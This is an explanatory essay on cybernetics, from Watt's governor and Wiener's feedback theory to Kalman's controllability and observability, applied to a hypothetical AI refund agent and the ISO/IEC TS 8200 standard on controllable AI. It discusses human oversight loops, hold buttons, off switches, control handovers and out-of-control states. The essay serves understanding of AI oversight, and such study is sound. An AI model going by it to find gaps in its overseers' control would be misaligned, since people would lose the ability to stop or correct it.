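# Cybernetics and the ideas of control, management and governance in AI

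## How cybernetics began and what a control loop is

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. The name comes from *Cybernetics* (1948), in which Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a ship's steering engine, a thermostat and a human arm reaching for a pencil all work by feedback. Feedback means using a system's measured results to decide the next action on it.

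Cybernetics matters again because of AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions themselves. A company that gives an agent access to its money has to control, manage and govern it. These are different jobs, though everyday English hardly separates them. Cybernetics offers an exact account of control, but people disagree about how far that account applies to management and governance.

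### From steam engines to anti-aircraft guns

Engineers used feedback long before they had a theory of it. A steam engine slows down when its load increases, and someone has to open the steam valve wider to restore its speed. Around 1788 James Watt's workshop automated this adjustment with the fly-ball governor, a device adapted from windmills. Two weighted balls hang from arms on a shaft that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage of rods narrows the valve; when it slows, they drop and the valve opens. The governor recovers most of the lost speed, but not all of it. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, explains that the balls must hang lower to hold the valve wider open, and they hang lower only if the engine runs slightly slower than before.

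Governors could also make a machine's motion unstable. The astronomer George Airy used one to turn a telescope against the earth's rotation and keep a star in view, and reported in 1840 that the machine "became perfectly wild". The physicist James Clerk Maxwell explained why in *On Governors* (1868). He treated the motion of a governed machine as steady rotation plus a disturbance, and showed that the disturbance can do four things: grow steadily, shrink steadily, swing back and forth ever more widely, or swing back and forth ever less. A good governor allows only the two that shrink. Maxwell expressed this as a condition on the roots of an equation (their real parts must all be negative), though he could solve the problem completely only for equations up to the third degree. He also distinguished "moderators", which only reduce a change in speed and by this definition include Watt's governor,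 from true governors, which keep adding correction for as long as the speed is off and so bring it back exactly.

Wiener came to cybernetics through gunnery. Aircraft in the Second World War flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of the shells fired at them, so a gunner had to aim at the place where shell and plane would meet. The simplest prediction was that the plane would fly straight on, which was reasonable until the first shell burst and the pilot started to dodge. But the pilot could dodge only within limits. Too sharp a turn would knock him out or break up the plane, the aircraft took time to answer its controls, and pilots under fire tended to fall back on their training. Wiener and his partner Julian Bigelow thought these limits made the plane's motion regular enough that it was worth trying to predict a curved path from the track so far, and they began designing a machine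 to do it.

The machine was a disappointment. According to Wiener, the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curves, although the government found the mathematics useful for smoothing data. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, says the project was not a success. But it forced Wiener and Bigelow to think about people as parts of a machine, because they had to describe mathematically both the person pointing the gun and the person flying the target. They concluded that deliberate movement depends on feedback. When someone picks up a pencil, the nervous system continually receives information about how far the hand still has to go, and the movement closes the gap. The person does not order each muscle to contract.

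Doctors could check a consequence of this idea. Engineers knew that too strong a correction makes a ship's rudder overshoot one way and then the other, until the steering mechanism swings wildly and breaks down. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients behaved like that, and he said at once that some did. In purpose tremor, which often follows injury to the cerebellum, a patient reaching for a cigarette swings his hand past it, then back past it again. Wiener called this a "most significant confirmation", but it is better described as a striking resemblance, since a symptom that looks like a failing steering engine could still have some other cause. The three men set out their general argument in a 1943 paper about purpose, and Wiener's book extended it to computing, the theory of information and psychiatry. As Pickering points out, engineers already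 knew about negative feedback (feedback that works against a departure from the target). Cybernetics was a new field because of its claim that the same analysis applied to machines, animals and human beings.

Wiener's circle coined the name "cybernetics" in the summer of 1947 from the Greek *kubernetes*, steersman. They chose it partly because ships' steering engines were among the earliest feedback mechanisms and partly as a tribute to Maxwell's article on governors, since "governor" comes from a Latin corruption of the same Greek word. Wiener called that article the first significant paper on feedback, although the textbook history credits Airy with first analysing instability in a feedback system. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener admits he learned only afterwards that the French physicist Ampère had used the word for political science in the early nineteenth century. The related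 word "governance" reached English in the fourteenth century through Old French and the Medieval Latin *gubernantia*, according to Dictionary.com.

### The parts of a control loop

A house has a gas furnace and a thermostat on the living-room wall. It is 50°F outside, and at 6 a.m. the thermostat's setting rises from 55°F to 65°F. The room is now colder than the setting, so the thermostat opens the gas valve, and the furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it. When the temperature rises slightly above 65°F, the thermostat shuts the furnace off. The house then cools to slightly below 65°F, and the thermostat turns the furnace on again. This cycle repeats all day.

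The house is the controlled system. The loop is meant to control its state, the facts about a system at one moment that, together with whatever acts on it, determine what it can do next. The only part of the house's state that matters for the thermostat is temperature. The setting of 65°F is the target. A thermometer inside the thermostat is the sensor, and the furnace with its valve is the actuator, the part that can change the temperature. The controller observes the system and acts on it to bring about chosen states. Here it is the thermostat's switching mechanism, which compares the reading with the setting and turns the furnace on or off. A disturbance is anything not set by the controller that pushes the system away from the desired state, such as heat leaking through the walls, wind or an open door.

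A fault or limit in any one part can make the whole loop fail. The furnace must be able to produce more heat than the house loses on the coldest day, or the house will get cold however well the thermostat switches the furnace. The sensor measures the temperature in only one spot. In an example from Pearson's chapter, a roaring fire in the living room keeps the thermostat from turning on the furnace while somebody in the study freezes. The loop is working correctly, but it responds only to the temperature in the living room.

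"Control" has a milder meaning in cybernetics than in ordinary speech. Encyclopedia.com's article on *Cybernetics* describes it as attaining and maintaining desired states, as opposed to restricting what others do. A thermostat, for example, keeps a house near a set temperature.

### Open and closed loops

A control loop is closed when the controller uses measurements of the result to choose its next action, and open when it does not. Wiener described feedback as control based on a machine's "actual performance rather than its expected performance". His example of an open loop is the set of little figures that dance on top of a music box, which move in a fixed pattern whatever happens to them. He used an elevator to show why an open loop can be dangerous. If the outer door opens because somebody ordered the elevator to that floor, a passenger may step into an empty shaft. The door should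 open only when the elevator is there.

A car's cruise control shows how much difference this makes. In the textbook's simplified model, one degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% uphill grade takes off 5 mph. Write y for the speed in mph, u for the throttle angle in degrees and w for the grade in percent, and

y = 10(u − 0.5w).

Suppose the driver wants r = 65 mph. An open-loop controller doesn't use the speedometer and sets the throttle to u = r/10, which is 6.5 degrees. Putting that into the first equation gives y = r − 5w. The car goes exactly 65 mph on a level road and 60 mph on a 1% hill.

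A closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and opens the throttle in proportion to the shortfall, u = 10(r − y). Substituting again gives y = 100(r − y) − 5w, and collecting the terms in y gives

y = (100r − 5w)/101.

Now the hill slows the car by only about 0.05 mph instead of 5, a reduction by a factor of 101. But even on the flat the car does only 64.36 mph, because this controller opens the throttle only when the car is below the target speed. Watt's governor had the same weakness. The driver can compensate by setting the target slightly above 65.

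The closed loop is also less affected by errors in the designer's model of the car. If the engine loses some power, so that a degree of throttle adds 9 mph instead of 10, the open-loop car drops to 58.5 mph on a level road, while the closed-loop car does about 64.3. The open-loop controller works only as long as its designer's figure for the engine is accurate. Stronger correction shrinks the closed loop's error further, but the model ignores the time a real car takes to respond. Past a certain point, stronger correction may make the loop unstable, as happens when a public-address system squeals because its microphone picks up its own loudspeakers.

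An open loop can work well when disturbances are predictable. Power station operators know roughly when demand for electricity will rise during the day, so they can have the boiler make more steam before the pressure drops. Engineers call it feedforward when a controller acts on advance warning of a disturbance, before the disturbance affects the result. Designers often combine feedforward with feedback, which deals with the disturbances nobody foresaw.

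### An AI agent that grants refunds

In a hypothetical example, an online retailer uses an AI agent to grant refunds, and nobody approves ordinary payments in advance. A customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked. The agent reads the message, looks up the order and the courier's record, asks for a photograph if it needs one, and then pays, declines or passes the case to an employee.

The agent is a controller because it observes claims and acts to settle them. It runs this refund loop, while the retailer runs a second loop, an oversight loop, to keep the agent under control. The same part can play a different role in each loop.

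| Part | Heated house | Refund loop | Oversight loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled system | The house | Customers' open claims | The agent and the payments it makes |
| Target | 65°F | Valid claims paid, invalid ones declined | Wrong payments below a level the retailer has chosen |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Messages, photographs, order and courier records | Payment log, complaints, spot checks by staff |
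| Controller | Thermostat's switch | The agent | A monitoring program or a supervisor |
| Actuator | Furnace and valve | Payment system | A hold on payments, a lower spending limit, an off switch |
| Disturbance | Heat loss, wind, open doors | Broken parcels, false claims | A wave of fraud, a faulty product, a change to the AI model |

Either loop can be open, which means that the results of an action aren't used to correct the next one. The agent's loop is open if it orders a payment and tells the customer that the money has arrived without checking whether the bank accepted the transfer. The oversight loop is open if the retailer writes careful instructions, tests the agent for a week and never looks at the payment log again. That may go well for months, until fraudsters find a story that the agent believes. Reading the log closes the oversight loop, but the retailer still lacks information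 it needs, because the log records which payments went out and not which customers deserved them.

Three working definitions follow, each with its place in the example:

- Control is bringing a system into chosen states, or keeping it there, by observing it and acting on it, as when a monitoring program spots a second refund for the same lamp and stops the payment.
- Management is organising people, machines and resources to reach objectives under someone's authority, as when the head of customer service runs the refund operation and decides which cases go to the agent and how many staff handle the others.
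- Governance is setting purposes and limits, deciding who may decide, and holding them answerable, as when the retailer's board settles what refunds are for, how much the agent may pay out unsupervised, and who answers for it when the agent gets it wrong.

Control, management and governance are easy to mix up because the words overlap in meaning. The American Heritage Dictionary (2022) lists under "govern" both what a valve does to a fuel supply and the exercise of political authority. According to the historical dictionary entry *Control v*, "control" first meant checking payments against a duplicate register, which is a manager's job in a modern company. In a small enough shop, the owner decides what refunds are for, runs the returns desk and stops the bad payment, and has no reason to notice that these are different things.

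## What it means for a machine to have a purpose

Somebody or something must first choose the states that a controller brings a system into. A thermostat keeps a house at 65°F because a person turned the dial. The founders of cybernetics nevertheless thought that some machines have purposes in their own right, and that an observer can recognise these purposes by watching the machine. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow made this case in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Teleology means explaining things by their ends, and scientists distrusted it because it seemed to let the future cause the present.

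### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and his colleagues described every object, living or not, by its input and output, regardless of what it was made of. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that changes the object. Behaviour is any change in the object relative to its surroundings. They then sorted behaviour with four questions, asking each one only about behaviour for which the previous answer was yes.

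| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active: a cat running | Passive: a thrown stone, a soaring bird |
| Can an observer interpret the action as directed at a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: random shooting |
| Do signals from the goal change the action while it is under way? | Feedback: a hand bringing a glass to the mouth | No feedback: a frog striking at a fly |
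| Does the action anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat heading off a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following whatever attracts it |

On this account, a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The three men admitted that the words "may be interpreted" were vague, but they thought voluntary action showed that purpose was real, since people choose what to reach for, not which muscles to contract. They suggested that physiologists could not reproduce a voluntary act by stimulating the motor cortex because the stimulation triggers the output pathways without triggering a purpose.

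A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Using a sling or a bow requires a still higher order. An animal's senses and nervous system limit the predictions it can make. A bloodhound following a trail makes no predictions, because smell gives it information about distance but not time. The paper speculates that the nervous systems of rats and dogs cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, while those of humans may go much higher.

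The refund agent fits the scheme easily. It is active because its power comes from the retailer's computers, not from the customer's message. An observer can interpret its behavior as directed at settling claims. It uses feedback if it checks that a payment has arrived, and it predicts if it offers a replacement lamp because it expects the customer to turn down a voucher.

### Does purpose require feedback?

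The central claim of the 1943 paper is that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Purposeful behaviour is behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed at a goal.
2. An object can attain a goal only if signals from the goal direct its behaviour at some time.
3. Behaviour that such signals direct is behaviour under negative feedback.
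4. So all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback.

If this is right, teleology is scientifically respectable, because it does not require the future to act on the present. The torpedo turns because of the gap between its heading and the ship's position at that moment. Rosenblueth and his colleagues accordingly restricted the word "teleological" to purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback.

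But their own table contains purposeful behaviour without feedback. A frog strikes so fast that nerve impulses from its eye have no time to alter the movement. Signals from the fly reached the frog before it struck, so the second premise holds, but the third fails because nothing corrects the strike once it has begun. Another of their cases, a machine that cannot sense light but that someone has set to hit a lamp, is worse for the argument. No signal from the lamp reaches this machine. If a signal directed its course, that signal went to the eyes of the person who aimed it. So either the machine has a purpose without feedback, or the purpose belongs to the machine and the person together. The paper leaves this unresolved. It does support the more modest claim that continuous feedback makes pursuing a goal more effective, especially when the goal moves.

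The three men rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. They gave the roulette wheel as an example of a device "designed precisely for purposelessness". A clock runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition. A gun may be used for a purpose, but it works just as well when fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, is purposeful in its own operation, because it turns when the ship turns.

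The roulette wheel is a poor example of a machine without a purpose. The philosopher Ernst von Glasersfeld objected in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) that its makers designed it to produce random numbers and would think it a costly failure if it didn't. Both sides have a point, because the casino has a purpose for the wheel, but the wheel does not steer towards any number. The clock is a harder case, because if it lacks a purpose for having no final condition, then a thermostat, which keeps working all winter, lacks one too. A better reason to exclude the clock is that nothing inside it responds when it runs slow, but that reason relies on feedback, not on the "final condition" in the definition.

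### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, and Rosenblueth and Wiener answered him in the same issue. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) argued that the definitions were too broad. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, then a motionless object, such as a lamp-post on a busy street, "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also gave the example of a magnetic compass, whose needle swings back to north when pushed aside and so would seem to have north as its goal.

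His other main objection was that a goal may not exist. Someone can dig all summer for treasure that nobody buried. The digging is purposeful, yet no signal can come from treasure that isn't there, and no final condition relates the digger to it. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A heated house stays near 65°F, but it also burns gas and wears out a valve, and it is unclear why the temperature should count as the goal unless we consider what people want from the heating.

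Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Richard Taylor objected to nearly everything in the 1943 paper. Their best example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, is a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked whether the analysis would differ if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. The man would have to dodge in the same way. This is a good reason to study both cars by the same methods, but it doesn't show that the mechanical car has a purpose of its own, since somebody presumably built it and sent it after him.

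According to von Glasersfeld, Rosenblueth and Wiener later classed the compass needle's motion as passive but still thought it desirable to regard it as purposeful, with the resting position as the goal. This was a major concession, because in 1943 they had held that only active behaviour could be purposeful. If a passive needle qualifies, it is hard to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

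Taylor argued in a rejoinder that purpose requires a desire for something and a belief, perhaps an unconscious one, that the behaviour will help to bring it about. This account includes the treasure hunter, who wants the treasure and believes it is there, but excludes the torpedo unless torpedoes have beliefs and desires.

Later philosophers tried to save the cybernetic approach by adding conditions that would exclude the marble. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tested several conditions based on the work of the philosopher Ernest Nagel, mostly using pendulums. One condition is that a goal-directed system must depend on at least two independent variables. A pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because gravity acts on the pendulum and the local temperature changes its length. Another condition is that two independent forces must restore the system to its goal, which a pendulum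 with a steel bob above a magnet meets. Requiring the two forces to work in coordination excludes that pendulum, but it also excludes a standard example of a real goal-directed system, the kidneys and muscles that together keep the water in a mammal's blood at about 90%. Requiring an indirect chain of causes doesn't help either. Bedau imagined a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, which meets this condition but has no more purpose than a plain pendulum.

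### Serving a purpose and having one

Hans Jonas, a philosopher who wrote about the nature of living things, went further in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). He accused the cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launch it. An unguided shell does too, though less accurately, and adding a steering mechanism would not give it a purpose of its own.

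Jonas thought the cybernetic picture of an animal left out wanting. In that picture, an animal has senses, the power to move, and feedback between the two, but no reason to care how things turn out. A machine continues to exist when it is switched off, but an animal must keep eating to go on existing. The animal therefore needs food and wants it, which makes food a goal for it.

The best reply available to a cyberneticist starts from the way a feedback device holds its goal. Von Glasersfeld took it from William Powers, who argued in a 1973 book that a control system acts to bring what it senses into line with an internal reference. The reference is a stored value, such as the thermostat's setting. It sits inside the mechanism, and it exists now. This deals with much of what Taylor said:

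- The compass has no reference of its own. The magnetic field outside wholly determines where the needle settles, as the wind does for a weathervane. A thermostat in a room at 60°F may turn the furnace on or leave it off, depending on the setting.
- A goal can be out of reach or fail to exist. If someone sets the thermostat to 95°F in January, the furnace may run all day and never get there. The setting is real even though no such warm room ever will be.
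- An observer can find out what the goal is by disturbing the system. Open a window, and the furnace burns more gas while the temperature stays nearly the same. The loop is controlling the temperature, then, and not the gas.

The reply works well for thermostats but less well for Watt's governor, which has no stored number to compare with the engine's speed. The weight of its balls and the shape of its linkage fix the speed it maintains. One could call that arrangement a reference, but then one could also call the shape of the bowl a reference for the marble.

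The reply is less effective against Jonas. Von Glasersfeld himself says that the user always sets the goal in mechanical and electronic devices. *The Things We Do* likewise describes cruise control as a machine that holds, as a signal, the desired speed supplied by a human operator. Von Glasersfeld still thinks it legitimate to speak of a purpose in the machine, a point he borrows from the cyberneticist Gordon Pask, who held that anything with a purpose for it, such as a cigarette lighter, also has a purpose in it. On this view, the torpedo has a purpose in it even though that purpose came from the navy. But von Glasersfeld contrasts such devices with a prisoner planning an escape, who forms his own goal from memories of life outside.

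A clerk at a returns desk pursues goals that the shop gave him, and people still regard him as having purposes, so the origin of a goal can't be the whole difference between people and machines. The clerk also wants his wages, though, and he can quit. Jonas's argument from need comes closer to explaining the difference, but it isn't decisive. An engineer could build a robot that must find its own charger or stop working for good. Jonas could answer that stopping is no loss to the robot. The dispute would then be about whether anything matters to the robot, which can't be settled by watching it look for the charger.

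Bedau suggests, without appealing to feelings, that a system is goal-directed partly because what it does is good for something or someone. If the marble and bowl were an organ of balance inside an animal, the marble would roll exactly as before, but it would now have a function because the animal benefits. A steam engine's governor benefits the people who use the engine. This account explains why the pendulums seem purposeless, but it makes benefit part of having a goal at all. The thermostat at 95°F is a problem for that view, because the setting may be a mistake that does nobody any good, and the furnace still pursues it. It seems better to ask separately whether a system pursues a goal, whose goal it is, and whether the goal is worth pursuing. Only the first question can be answered by looking at feedback.

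### Whose goal the refund agent pursues

Suppose two retailers use the same AI agent, with the same records and payment system. One tells it to pay every valid claim, and the other tells it to pay as little as it can while leaving no complaint open. Each sells 1,000 lamps at $40, all of which arrive cracked, and every buyer asks for a refund.

The agent at the first shop pays out $40,000. The agent at the second shop refuses every customer at first and observes how they respond. If 700 give up and 300 complain, it pays the 300 and closes every case for $12,000, keeping $28,000 that belongs to the other 700. Yet it has observed its results, corrected its actions and reached its target, so an engineer who checked only the control loop would find no fault at either shop.

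The second retailer could add another loop that tracks whether customers come back and raises payments when too many of them leave. This might well produce fairer refunds. But the new loop's target would be keeping customers, so it would do nothing to stop the retailer from cheating any customer who was never going to return. Each further loop would also need a target, so at some point a person or a board has to decide what refunds are for. They can use cybernetics to work out what each choice would lead to, but not to decide whether it is acceptable to keep the money of 700 people who gave up. Wiener recognised this kind of limit when he tied "the evaluation of human purposes" to ethics, and he warned in 1960 that a wrongly chosen purpose is most dangerous in a machine that acts too fast for people to step in.

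An AI agent chooses some goals for itself. It decides on its own that a photograph of a particular lamp would help settle the claim, just as the prisoner works out the steps of his escape. But the retailer supplied the purpose that the photograph serves, and choosing steps towards that purpose is much less than setting final goals. If an agent did set final goals, that would raise the question of whether to treat an AI system as a goal-setter at all.

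The difference between pursuing a goal and choosing one distinguishes control from governance. Suppose a finance manager at the first shop changes the agent's instructions to match the second shop's. The agent will pursue the new target as steadily as the old one, and it would do the same if the change came from the board or from a thief with a stolen password. A monitoring program can confirm that the agent is following its instructions, but the board's decisions about authority and responsibility determine whether the manager had the right to change them and who now owes 700 customers an explanation.

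## Control as moving a system from one state to another

Once someone has chosen a goal, the controller has to move the system from its present state to the goal state. This isn't always possible, because there may be no route between the two states, or the controller may be unable to determine the present state.

### Ashby's table of transitions

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) described a machine by listing its states and recording which state follows each one. A state here is any well-defined condition that an observer can recognise if it occurs again. His example of a controllable machine has four states (a, b, c and d) and a switch with three positions.

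| Present state | Next state, switch at R1 | Next state, switch at R2 | Next state, switch at R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | b | d |
| b | d | a | c |
| c | d | d | d |
| d | b | c | b |

With the switch at R1, a machine in state a moves to c. Ashby asks the reader to find switch positions that take the machine from c to a, which is easiest to do by working backwards. The machine can reach a only from b, with the switch at R2. It goes from d to b with the switch at R1 or R3, and from c to d with the switch at any position. The operator can therefore use any position for the first step, R1 for the second and R2 for the third, and the machine will go c, d, b, a.

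The operator can move the machine to any state but can't keep it there, because no state in this table leads to itself. The closest he can come to holding it in a is to leave the switch at R2, so that the machine alternates between a and b.

Ashby insisted on distinguishing a machine's changes from state to state, which result from its own working, from changes in its way of behaving, which someone outside makes, for example by turning a switch. An AI agent that handles refunds makes the first kind of change when it moves a claim from review to payment. A manager makes the second kind by rewriting the agent's instructions.

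The table is useful only if each entry contains a single state. Ashby imagined recording the position of a 40 cm pendulum every quarter of a second. If someone pulls it 30° to one side and lets go, the readings are 30°, 10° and then 24° on the other side. But if they hold it still at 10° and let go, it is at 3° a quarter of a second later, so the angle alone does not determine what comes next. The experimenter also has to record the pendulum's speed and direction. Ashby concluded that a "system" is a list of variables, not the physical object, and that an experimenter must revise the list until the same state always has the same successor. Sometimes only a probability is this consistent, as with a roulette wheel, where nobody can predict the next colour but the chance of red stays the same.

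The refund agent might look erratic for the same reason as the pendulum. It pays one claim for a cracked lamp but passes an identical claim to an employee. If the second customer has already had four refunds this month, adding past refunds to the list of variables may explain the difference.

### Controllability and observability

A table works for four states but not for a temperature, which can take any value. The general form replaces the table with a function. Write x for the present state, x′ for the next one, u for the controller's action, w for the disturbance and y for what the controller can measure:

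x′ = f(x, u, w)

y = h(x)

For a heated house, x is the temperature, u is whether the furnace is on, w is the weather and y is the thermometer reading. In Ashby's table, u is the position of the switch, and there is no disturbance w.

In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, asked which limits on control come from the system itself. He defined the state as the smallest set of numbers needed now to predict what the system will do later. A state is controllable if some series of actions brings the system from there to the desired state in a finite time, and a system is completely controllable if every state is controllable. A system is completely observable if a finite run of measurements is enough to determine all its state variables. Gilbert (1963) quotes a plainer definition of complete controllability, that "any initial state can be transferred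 to any desired state".

The refund agent gives a case small enough to do by hand. Let x1 be the number of dollars by which the agent overpays on each refund, and x2 the total it has overpaid so far. Each step is one refund. The retailer can change the agent's generosity by an amount u, and there are no disturbances:

x1′ = x1 + u

x2′ = x2 + x1

If the agent overpays by $5 a time and has already overspent by $100, then after one more refund the overspend is $105.

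In matrix form this is x′ = Ax + bu, where the rows of A are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and b = (1, 0). The test for controllability compares b, which shows the variables an action changes at once, with Ab, which shows the effect of that change one step later. Here Ab = (1, 1). Neither vector is a multiple of the other, so the matrix with columns b and Ab has rank 2. This equals the number of variables, so the system is completely controllable. The retailer can also influence the overspend, one refund later, by acting only on the agent's generosity.

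Suppose instead that the retailer can act only on x2, by moving money into the refund account. Then b and Ab are both (0, 1), so the rank is only 1. No amount of money added to the account changes how generous the agent is.

The test for observability works on the measurements. If the retailer measures only x1, the measurement vector is c = (1, 0), and cA is also (1, 0). The rank is 1, and x2 is out of sight. One shop may have overspent nothing and another $10,000, but if both agents now overpay by $5, the two shops will get identical readings for ever. If the retailer measures only x2, then c = (0, 1) and cA = (1, 1), and the rank is 2. Readings of $100 and then $105 give the overspend directly, and the difference between them gives the $5. (A real shop would find x2 hard to measure, since the payment log alone doesn't give it.)

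So in this system the better place to act is the worse place to measure. Kalman proved that swapping a system's inputs with its outputs and reversing the direction of time turns the test for controllability into the test for observability.

### What a route may cost

Kalman also proved that, in a completely controllable linear system with n variables, a feedback rule can bring any state to zero in at most n steps. For the refund agent, the rule is u = −2x1 − x2. If generosity starts at $5 and the overspend at $100, the first action is u = −110, which changes generosity to −$105 and the overspend to $105. The second action is u = 105, which brings both to zero.

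The arithmetic is right, but a generosity of −$105 means paying a customer $105 less than the shop owes, which is impossible if the lamp cost $40. The retailer could instead underpay 21 customers by $5 each, but that would take $105 from people who had nothing to do with the mistake. If the retailer rules out underpayment, x1 can't go below zero and the overspend can never fall. The rank test still gives 2, because it checks only whether a path between the two states exists and ignores the states along that path.

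Limits on the size of an action also matter. In the refund system they only slow the return to zero, because neither variable multiplies on its own. But suppose false claims double every day and the staff can stop at most 10 a day. If there are 9 claims, they double to 18 and the staff stop 10, leaving 8. The number then falls to 6, 2 and zero over the next three days. If there are 11 claims, they double to 22 and stopping 10 leaves 12, which grows to 14 and then 18 over the next two days. Kalman showed more generally that when a system grows unaided and the controller's actions have a maximum size, the controller can bring the system back only from states within a bounded region.

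Observability limits what a tester can learn about a system from outside. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that any linear system can be split into four parts according to whether each is controllable and whether it is observable. Experiments that apply inputs and record outputs can identify only the part that is both. A tester who adjusts the agent's generosity and measures nothing else will arrive at a one-variable model that fits every reading perfectly but leaves out the overspend.

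These proofs cover linear systems, and Kalman wrote that nothing was known about the nonlinear case. He noted that Edward Moore had proved much the same thing about machines with finitely many states, like Ashby's. An AI model is neither linear nor small enough to tabulate, so nobody can run the rank tests on one directly. But the failure in the example doesn't depend on linearity, because measurements can't reveal a variable that never affects anything the retailer measures.

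### A standard for controllable AI

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200), published in April 2024 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, applies these ideas to AI systems. It takes its definition of control from engineering: monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting the system when the two don't match. A controller is an authorised human or other external agent that does this. Under the standard, an AI system never controls itself, so if a product contains both an AI model and a program that can stop it, the program counts as a separate system outside the AI. The document sets aside another sense of "control", also used in risk-management standards, which is an organisation's power to restrict risky activities.

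An AI system is controllable if it presents its states to a controller well enough to be controlled, and if it accepts and carries out instructions that cause state transitions. These conditions resemble Kalman's observability and controllability but are looser. For example, a button that changed only the agent's greeting would satisfy the second condition, read literally, because pressing it causes a transition. Another clause of the definition is closer to Kalman's concepts because it ties controllability to whether the system can reach a target state, which designers choose from the states that the people concerned find acceptable.

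The standard's other terms fit the refund agent as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control point | A part of the system's interface where a controller can act on it | The hold button, the off switch, the agent's written instructions |
| Span of control | The control points that serve a particular purpose | For stopping a payment at once: the hold button and the off switch |
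| Transfer of control | One controller releases the control points and another takes them over | At 6 p.m. a supervisor hands over to a monitoring program |
| Safe state | A state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control | A doubtful claim on hold |
| Unsafe state | Any other state, including an uncertain one | A false claim with payment queued |
| Out-of-control state | An unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions | The agent goes on paying after its link to the hold button fails |

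A transfer of control does not itself change the agent, and the danger lies in any gap between one controller and the next. If the supervisor logs out at 6:00 p.m. and the monitoring program starts at 6:05, nobody can press the hold button for five minutes, even though the agent would have obeyed.

ISO/IEC also distinguish being safe from working as specified. In their example, an AI system blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the borrower won't repay. The system has failed at its task, but they don't consider its state unsafe just because it failed. The borrower may disagree, since "unwanted consequences" must be unwanted by somebody. A retailer could use the same reasoning to classify every wrongly refused refund as safe. The definition is usable only once somebody with the right to decide has listed the unwanted consequences.

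### A payment that nobody can undo

The standard lists three causes of a state transition: a controller's action, the system's own operation, and an outside event. The table below shows how the first two affect one false claim, which the agent will pay if nobody intervenes. As in Ashby's table, each entry is the next state.

| Supervisor's action | In review | Payment queued | On hold | Declined | Paid |
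|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Payment queued | Paid | On hold | Declined | Paid |
| Hold | On hold | On hold | On hold | On hold | Paid |
| Reopen | In review | In review | In review | In review | Paid |
| Decline | Declined | Declined | Declined | Declined | Paid |

The supervisor can move the system from any of the first four states to every other state, but cannot move it out of "Paid", so the system as a whole is not completely controllable. The agent is still not out of control in the standard's sense, because it can receive and carry out any feasible instruction, even though none would take the system out of "Paid".

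The shop can ask for its money back, but the customer decides whether to return it, so that decision belongs under w, not u, in the general equation. Even if the customer repays the money, the claim enters a new state, "Repaid", in which the customer has had the use of the money and the staff have spent an afternoon writing letters. ISO/IEC recognise this problem under "side effects", where a transition may irreversibly change the system's surroundings. They mention manufacturing and materials processing, where a machine can't undo a cut in a sheet of steel.

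When a transition fails, the standard allows the system to return to its original state and try again. This common repair is risky when an action can't be reversed. Suppose the agent orders a refund, receives no confirmation and resets itself. Its records again show an unpaid claim, so it orders the refund a second time. But the first refund may have gone through with only the confirmation lost, and resetting the agent doesn't change the bank's state. A payment system that refuses a second refund for the same order would prevent the duplicate, whatever the agent's records show.

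The table also shows that the definition of a safe state is ambiguous. If the supervisor does nothing, the false claim goes from "In review" to "Payment queued" to "Paid". "In review" therefore leads to unwanted consequences if nobody acts, but need not if somebody does. A designer should distinguish states that lead to harm unless someone intervenes from states that lead to harm whatever anyone does. The supervisor's last chance to intervene comes at "Payment queued", and that state must last long enough for the supervisor to act. The standard recommends that every state last long enough for tests and operations. If the bank takes the order within a hundredth of a second, the supervisor can't press the hold button in time. A ten-minute wait before each payment would give the supervisor time to use it.

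### States that nobody has identified

All of this assumes that somebody has listed every state. For systems built with deep learning, the method behind today's language models, ISO/IEC write that nobody can determine all of a model's possible outputs in advance, so "unidentified states can always exist". This creates a problem because the standard classes uncertain states as unsafe. If an unidentified state counts as uncertain, no retailer could show that its agent has only safe states.

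Recent work on language models helps explain what is missing. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that describes a language model in the state-space form above. The state is the whole sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) so far. At each step, either the model or someone outside it adds a token, and the longer sequence is the next state. The model usually picks its token at random according to probabilities it has calculated, so the next state is uncertain but its probability is fixed, as with the roulette wheel.

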